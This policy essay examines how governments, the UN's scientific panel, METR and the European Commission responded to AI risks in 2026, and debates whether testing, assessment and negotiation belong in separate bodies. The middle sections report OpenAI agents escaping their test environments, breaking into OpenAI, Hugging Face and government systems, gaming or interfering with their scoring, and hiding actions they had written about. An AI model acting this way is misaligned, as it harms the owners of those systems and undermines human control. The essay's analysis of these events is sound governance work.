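In late June the department allowed a limited release to selected partners. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found no clear explanation of which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol, and that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted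 partners. The voluntary framework, which the agencies had until August to finish, included both government access and trusted partners.

International bodies had little chance to take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian on 17 June while the two models were offline, but there is no sign this influenced the decision. The UN Panel published its first report on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, and the Global Dialogue first met five days later. The Network already existed, but nine of its ten members are foreign, and the letter, read literally, would have required Anthropic to get a licence before UK AISI's foreign staff could test the models.

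A layered scheme would have started with a test by CAISI or another institute. Scientists would then have compared the result with other evidence, and the government would have applied a threshold that states had agreed in advance. Instead, the government decided first, and the public still doesn't know what measurements, if any, it relied on. In the government's defence, the scheme is for agreements between states, and a national government that sees an urgent danger cannot wait for an annual report. But the decision cut off users in every country, and their governments had no test result to judge whether the danger was real or had passed.

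### A breach during a test

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got out of their test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own records | Control over its models |
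| August | METR | Its own investigation | No legal powers |
| 21 September | UN Panel | Both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | General Assembly resolution of 2025 |
| 23 September | UN Security Council | Briefings by Bengio and three chief executives | UN Charter |
| By mid-October | European Commission | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act |

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it before the two teams made contact.

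OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, as UK AISI and CAISI did with the American models in their Kimi K3 comparison. Testing in a layered scheme produces information about danger, but in this case the test itself caused the damage. None of the proposals for international AI governance makes a body responsible for the safety of tests.

The US government's June measures would not have helped much either. Officials had asked OpenAI to restrict who could use GPT-5.6, and the voluntary framework would give the government access to a model before its release to others. Both measures deal with outside users, but this danger arose while OpenAI was using its own models.

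The case was also less unusual than it first appeared. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier incident at the software repository RubyGems in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other parties' real systems during similar tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

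OpenAI imposed its own pauses. On 18 August it announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. It then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A company can act faster than any international body and knows its systems best, but it also decides for itself when the danger is over.

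METR carried out the main outside investigation. The UN Panel lists no safety institute among its principal sources for the case, though institutes may have contributed in confidence or through the "wider research" the Panel drew on. Either way, the Network was poorly prepared, because its July 2026 guidance did not yet cover agents.

### Is a study of one incident still an assessment?

On 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of how people could lose control of AI. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself.

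The members argue that three conditions came together that summer. The agents had a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), they were capable of pursuing it, and their environment allowed them to. The members trace such goals partly to training, in which a model may learn to exploit flaws in how its developers score it or even to interfere with the scoring.

The brief formally fits the UN Panel's mandate to synthesise existing research. The members relied on others' documents, ran no tests, and related the incident to earlier research on agents. They distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

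Reviewing this incident was different from reviewing hundreds of studies, where one study can reveal errors in another. The record of the incident came largely from OpenAI and Hugging Face, both of which had reputations to protect. METR provided an independent check, but as a non-profit it could not compel either company to hand over records. If METR and the two companies all missed something, the UN Panel had no obvious way to find it.

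Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, and argues that readers should distinguish what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. The number of actions alone is weak evidence that the agents had goals of their own, because software can perform thousands of actions while following a simple instruction.

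The members' main conclusion was that stopping the activity does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable agents. One incident is enough to support this cautious claim, which is only a warning against false reassurance. Showing how often agents behave this way would take more than one incident, because it would require data on the tests in which nothing went wrong.

Publishing quickly was probably worth some loss of certainty. The IPCC took almost three years to deliver its report on 1.5°C of warming after governments asked for it. After a similar delay, the UN Panel's brief might have been careful, but it would have described models that nobody used any more. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates, which is a sensible compromise if the members correct it as more evidence appears.

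### A dispute over blame

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the choice of this incident and to the members' explanation of it. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They want more attention on who built and deployed the system and less on what the model was supposedly trying to do.

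The members state that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet they also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues are particularly wary of treating the agents' written notes as evidence of intention. They reply that the notes are only plausible text, given the training data and the context.

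They are right that "willingly" goes further than the members' own disclaimer allows. But the notes may be useful evidence even if nobody knows what, if anything, the agents intended. If agents write about hiding an action and then hide it, investigators can use the notes to predict behaviour, as an engineer uses a faulty machine's log.

The two explanations are also more compatible than they appear in the dispute, because a company can be careless about containment and also train a model that looks for ways to escape. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" and described agents' adoption of their own goals as the graver concern. The members also attributed the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and access.

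The disagreement matters more for remedies. The members describe liability as an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, but they note that a court would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. They also discuss how insurers could encourage companies to prevent harm. Tucker and colleagues think that corporate liability is already enough reason to act and that the UN Panel did not need to rely on contested warnings about catastrophe.

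They have a good argument for governments, but the UN Panel could not have adopted it without recommending a policy. The law is also less settled than they imply. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. It is unclear how prosecutors could apply that instruction when no human directed the individual steps.

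### How close did the brief come to advice?

The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems. They presented these methods, which include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, as options "rather than issuing recommendations". This is a reasonable way to inform governments, though the choice of fields steers them somewhat, since governments regulate all three or treat them as matters of national security.

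The brief made no recommendations, but its publicity was less restrained. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Panel, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News presented this as a demand in its headline, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Most people who heard of the brief probably did so through this publicity, and would have had little reason to think that it made no recommendations.

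The members also suggested that keeping AI safe may now be a question of "collective security" and not only of how companies govern themselves. Their argument starts with the finding that agents can cause damage across borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. But at the UN, "collective security" means states acting together against a threat to peace under the authority of the Security Council, so by choosing that term, the members hinted at which institution should respond.

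Two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council. He told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent", and that companies that claimed to be trapped in a race could choose to slow down. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

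This is clearly advice, and the brief does not recommend licensing. In July Bengio had refused to propose an international testing body because recommendations would politicise the UN Panel's work. Stanciuc, Reuters and Xinhua all identified him as the Panel's co-chair when reporting his speech to the Council. He may have intended some of the proposals as his own, but a diplomat could easily have taken them for the Panel's. The written assessment mostly kept to its function, but Bengio, its best-known author, went beyond that function in his speech.

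### What governments did with it

France, which presided over the Security Council that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Amodei of Anthropic spoke alongside Bengio, so ambassadors heard from the company that had run the test, the company it had harmed and a competitor with similar incidents of its own. Neither METR nor a safety institute was among the invited briefers.

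The company heads also made proposals. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting incidents. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to evaluate the leading models. Their proposals overlap with existing work. The Network develops measurement methods, and the OECD has already defined an AI incident and has a common reporting format. The Council's members could have asked why this work had not been enough.

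Governments disagreed about whether to act together. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had called international AI oversight a "globalist scheme" that week, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). China, by contrast, was not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

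France wanted states to write rules together under the UN. Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Britain stressed transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over the need for global guardrails. All five countries can veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules while the United States and China remain divided.

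AI did receive far more political attention. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation identified a narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents as one of the week's main developments. The brief may have helped by giving officials a shared account of what had happened. But Trump and Xi Jinping already had plans to meet, and both governments had their own reasons to worry about AI agents that cross borders.

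The UN Panel officially reports to the Global Dialogue, which will not meet again until May 2027. The Council has no formal duty to consider the Panel's work, which excludes military matters. France nevertheless promptly brought the brief's subject before the Council. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had by then backed Amodei's call to slow development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Governments therefore had an assessment and several companies' stated willingness to accept limits, but no standing group of negotiators to turn either into a rule.

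### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission had the most authority of the public bodies that responded. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

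Under a layered scheme, a safety institute would establish the facts, the UN Panel would explain their wider importance, and governments would decide what companies must do. The Panel did its part, and METR did much of the institutes' work. The European Commission can both investigate and enforce, which makes it useful here but also breaks the separation between testing and government decisions. It can act without waiting for an international agreement because the EU's rules are already law.

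Those rules may not cover what happened. The Commission's powers to enforce them on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the breach. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If a court agreed, the Commission could penalise a company for a dangerous model once it was on the market, but might have no power over the same model during testing.

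## Should the three functions be kept apart?

The European Commission can both test AI models and fine the companies that make them. Under a strict layered scheme, this combination would be a fault. Scholars of scientific advice have argued about similar combinations since the 1980s, mostly in environmental policy, and their work gives good reasons to prevent negotiators from controlling scientific findings. The reasons for giving each function its own body are much weaker.

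### The linear model and its critics

Layering resembles the linear model of science advice, in which scientists first establish the facts and politicians then decide what to do. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes an extreme version in which scientists work insulated from politics, review each other's work and send decision-makers a report.

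Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, criticised the linear model in *The Honest Broker* (2007). According to a review in *The New Atlantis*, he thinks it works only in rare cases, where there are few options and people broadly agree on what they value. For example, if engineers find that a bolt cracks in flight, the finding nearly settles what to do, because everyone wants the aircraft to stay up. There is no such agreement on how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, so agreement on what AI can do will not produce agreement on how to regulate it. Yet anyone who believes in the linear model has a reason to attack the science to win the policy argument.

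Pielke describes four roles for an expert. A pure scientist gives no advice, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a policy, and an honest broker sets out the options. He mainly criticises the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a policy while appearing only to report the science. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that he accuses the IPCC of this because of the assumptions in its analysis.

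If Pielke is right, a rule against recommendations can backfire, because an assessor who may not give advice openly can still hide it in the choice of a scenario or adjective. It is safer to set out several policies with their likely effects, which the UN Panel came close to doing in its brief on AI agents. Pielke also argues, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, that one person can hardly act as arbiter or honest broker in a highly political setting. This is a reason to prefer committees to individual advisers, and not to treat Bengio's personal proposals as findings of the UN Panel.

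In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, argues that advisers draw the line between science and policy as they give advice, and that no such line exists beforehand. Knowledge produced for regulators has to meet society's expectations as well as scientific standards, so it can be attacked on either ground. Jasanoff's *Judgment Under Siege* (2020) calls conflicts over the line inevitable, including conflicts over who frames the problem. For AI, somebody has to decide whether "safety" covers a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers or only catastrophes, because no experiment can settle that question.

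If the line between science and politics keeps moving, somebody has to manage it. The political scientist David Guston suggested that "boundary organisations" working between the two could do this. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set three conditions for such a body. It involves people from both sides and professionals who mediate between them, it answers separately to each side, and it gives them something that both can use for their own ends. A patent, for example, lets a scientist prove who was first and a politician measure what research produces.

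One of their examples is the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund it jointly, so neither can easily dismiss its results as the other's propaganda. An AI testing institute could work the same way. But Guston and colleagues conceded that there was little sense of how much mixing of science and politics is productive and how much is destructive. A reputation for neutrality also doesn't guarantee an institution's survival. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had one, but a new Republican majority closed it in 1995, mainly to show that it could cut spending.

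### What makes evidence usable

Cash and colleagues wanted to know why decision-makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. They drew on research into American water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries.

Cash and colleagues begin their explanation with one scientist and one official. The official will use the scientist's findings only if they bear on a decision the official has to make (salience). If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must also judge whose work is sound (credibility). If a second official with different interests joins, each official will ask whether the process treated their concerns fairly (legitimacy).

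Evidence has to reach a minimum level of relevance, credibility and legitimacy. Governments in the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. Developing countries questioned the early IPCC because it lacked scientists and perspectives from the developing world.

Efforts to make findings more credible, evidence more relevant or the process fairer often weaken one of the other two qualities. Separating scientists from officials can make findings more credible, but the scientists may then study the wrong problem. Involving more governments can make the process fairer but also make its science look more political. Layering puts credibility first, so its designers need some other way to keep the evidence relevant and the process fair.

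A partial solution is for officials and scientists to work closely at one stage and separately at another. In the US National Assessment of climate change, groups of regional stakeholders helped set the questions, and experts then did the analysis.

### The case for separation

Negotiators tend to distrust evidence from the other side. Guston and colleagues describe studies of UN talks on the ozone layer, in which negotiators suspected scientific information of serving the country that produced it. They also needed science that their own citizens would not see as a political sell-out. Keeping an assessment's authors out of the negotiations removes one reason for suspicion, which is why Bengio and Ressa made no recommendations.

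Formal separation does not earn trust by itself, however. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Jasanoff argues that insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore trust. She proposes letting more people help frame the questions, paying more attention to dissent and admitting where the science falls short. Tucker and colleagues similarly want the UN Panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submit and its replies to experts' comments, and to state how confident it is in each conclusion. Such openness works best when assessment is separate from negotiation, because negotiators need some privacy to make concessions and a panel that also negotiated would find these measures much harder to adopt.

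The workload argument for keeping the functions apart is that no single body can be fast, expert and inclusive at once. Pouget and colleagues cite the first Safety Report as an example of the compromises that result. Its interim version appeared about six months after the Bletchley summit, but the writers had no way to use confidential company data or consider public comments, and Ireland's representative dissented over its "excessively negative" tone. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, can work with little government involvement partly because its science is fairly stable and it does not address the technology's economic benefits, but neither is true of AI assessment.

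This is a good argument for having several bodies, but not for dividing them by function. Pouget and colleagues themselves wanted two assessments that would differ in speed and in how much governments took part. One organisation could also give assessment, testing and norm-setting to separate departments, which might prevent a failed handover like the one in Katowice. But the political department could press the scientific one to change its findings to suit political aims.

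Testers have the most to lose from taking on a second role, because companies may be less willing to cooperate with a tester that can fine them. Pouget and colleagues noted that institutes with regulatory powers, such as the EU AI Office, may have a different relationship with industry from the other institutes. They also noted that all the institutes depend on government money, which exposes them to domestic political influence.

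The case for keeping testers out of diplomacy is stronger than the case for keeping them out of regulation. A company that cooperates voluntarily chooses what to show testers, while a regulator with legal powers can demand access. If the law is strong enough, testers who join a regulator may gain more access than they lose through reduced voluntary cooperation. But legal powers can't make foreigners trust a tester that represents its own country's interests. They need to run the model themselves, which they can do with an open Chinese model but not with an unreleased American one.

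### The case for overlap

Separate bodies working in sequence take time, and AI changes quickly. The UN Panel's members call the result an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists they may be too late to act on it. In the July 2026 report, published by the United Nations, the members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every d months, then over t months

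growth = 2^(t/d)

so between two annual reports it would grow about three to eight times. A finding about what agents cannot do might be wrong before governments met to discuss it. Cash and colleagues would call this a loss of salience, because information that comes too late can fail to influence anyone, however sound it is. At the launch, UN News reported, Guterres told governments, "do not wait".

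Separate bodies can still act quickly if governments set thresholds before the tests. Suppose that in 2025 states had agreed to oppose releasing the weights of any model that could take over a small company network by itself in at least one in ten attempts. The testers of Kimi K3 would then only have had to report that it did so in one attempt out of ten. Choosing a threshold that early is difficult, though, because a bad one could block harmless models or miss a danger nobody had foreseen.

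Testing also involves values, because somebody has to choose what to test. Clark Miller, who studied SBSTA for Guston's workshop, observed that a method for counting greenhouse gases contains judgements about what to measure as well as how. The same is true of AI tests. The UN Panel's members give the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses a local language and a mobile payment service. An English test built around bank fraud would miss it. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Whether testers should check for such translation errors before they check for hacking risks depends on whose safety comes first.

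A question chosen for political reasons can still have a factual answer. People from many countries could help choose what to test, and the testers could then do the work without them, much as in the US National Assessment. Jasanoff's work is a good reason not to let testers frame the problem alone, but it does not imply that politicians should help judge the results.

Regulators have a practical reason to employ their own testers. An official who cannot judge a company's test results has to rely on the company or on somebody else's experts, and may not know what to ask them. The UN Panel's members found that most governments are in this position.

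American regulators once filled similar gaps with committees of scientific advisers, which Jasanoff calls a "fifth branch" of government. *Back from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how companies began accusing the agencies and their advisers in the late 1970s of letting politics contaminate science. Ronald Reagan's White House supported the companies after 1980. Critics accused the advisers of reading too much into the evidence for regulation more often than they accused them of being too lenient with industry.

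The episode is a reason to have somebody else check the tests, but not a reason for regulators to do without testers. Without those advisers, the agencies would have depended more on the companies' own experts. Participants in the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the safety institutes, and several thought assessment should be continuous because models change.

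Duplication protects against the failure or capture of a single body, as Kerry and colleagues argued. It can also catch mistakes, but only if the bodies work independently. Suppose that each of two panels has a 20 per cent chance of missing a new danger. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If one copies the other, the chance stays at 20 per cent. The Safety Report and the UN Panel share some people and sources, so their combined protection falls between these two cases.

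Duplication also causes problems. In its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, calls the UN Panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same ground. That is probably too harsh, since neither has a standing mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI. But Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that some UN bodies lobby governments for stronger mandates at one another's expense, or give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules.

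### How AI differs from climate change

AI differs from climate change in four ways that affect the case for layering, so the climate precedent is less helpful than it seems. The table's AI figures come from the UN Panel's July report.

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly public, from many institutions | Much of it confidential and held by companies |
| Pace | Five to nine years between IPCC assessments | Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, up from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026 |
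| Source | Every country emits greenhouse gases | The United States and China produced 94 of 107 notable models in 2025 |
| Measurement | Established methods and agreed units | New methods, and many tests that soon become too easy |

If companies keep their best evidence secret, a panel that reads only published research will miss it, which weakens the case for such a panel. Secrecy also strengthens the case for separate testers to act as intermediaries, as Pouget and colleagues proposed. Some checks need very deep access, such as training a program on a model's internal signals to estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could do this with a closed model only if the company gave them much more access than customers have.

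Rapid change is the clearest problem for layering, because every handover takes time. Testers should therefore be able to report directly to governments as well as to a scientific panel, and the panel needs to publish short briefs between its annual reports.

Because advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, the two governments could limit many of the risks without a universal treaty, and they do not need a UN panel to learn what their own companies are doing. But both want their companies to succeed, and most other countries cannot check what either government reports. A small island state can compare one estimate of global temperature with several others, but it has nothing to compare with an American or Chinese test of an unreleased model. On balance, this concentration strengthens the case for assessors and testers who do not work for either government.

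Strictly separating testers from assessors is unwise because methods for measuring AI are immature. A score means little until the reader knows how the testers obtained it, as the Network found when three institutes gave one model three different scores. A panel therefore needs to question the testers as well as read their results. Norm-setters also need to hear from testers, or they may write rules that nobody can check. People often call for human oversight of AI, for instance, but the UN Panel's members note that nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement.

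Weak testing methods are another reason to keep measurement out of political negotiations. When several methods are defensible, a delegate can argue for the one that makes companies from their own country look best, and testers have no settled practice to cite against it.

Together, the differences are reasons not to make each body wait for the one before it, and not to separate testing from assessment. They also make it more important to keep testing and assessment separate from negotiation.

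### When does overlap do harm?

Overlap is harmful when people with a stake in a decision also control the evidence for it and nobody independent can check it. A regulator that runs its own tests has a stake in the result, but this can still work if another institute can repeat the tests or a company can challenge them in court. Where outsiders can check the evidence, overlap mainly wastes time and money.

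The overlap between the two scientific assessments is harmless. Both cover risks to jobs, biosecurity and personal autonomy. Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw the major reports as one reason for growing agreement about risks across international forums. The repetition takes up experts' time and may make that agreement look stronger than it is. But neither group of experts decides what governments do, and anyone can follow the references and compare the conclusions.

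The American arrangement for the most advanced models is more worrying. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps to design the classified tests and decides which models the framework covers. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an interest in which models exist and who gets them first. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the framework would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. If CAISI found a model poor at hacking and the NSA disagreed, neither the company nor a foreign government could easily judge which was right. The US government could have experts with no part in the decision review the tests in private, which would reduce the danger without making the tests public.
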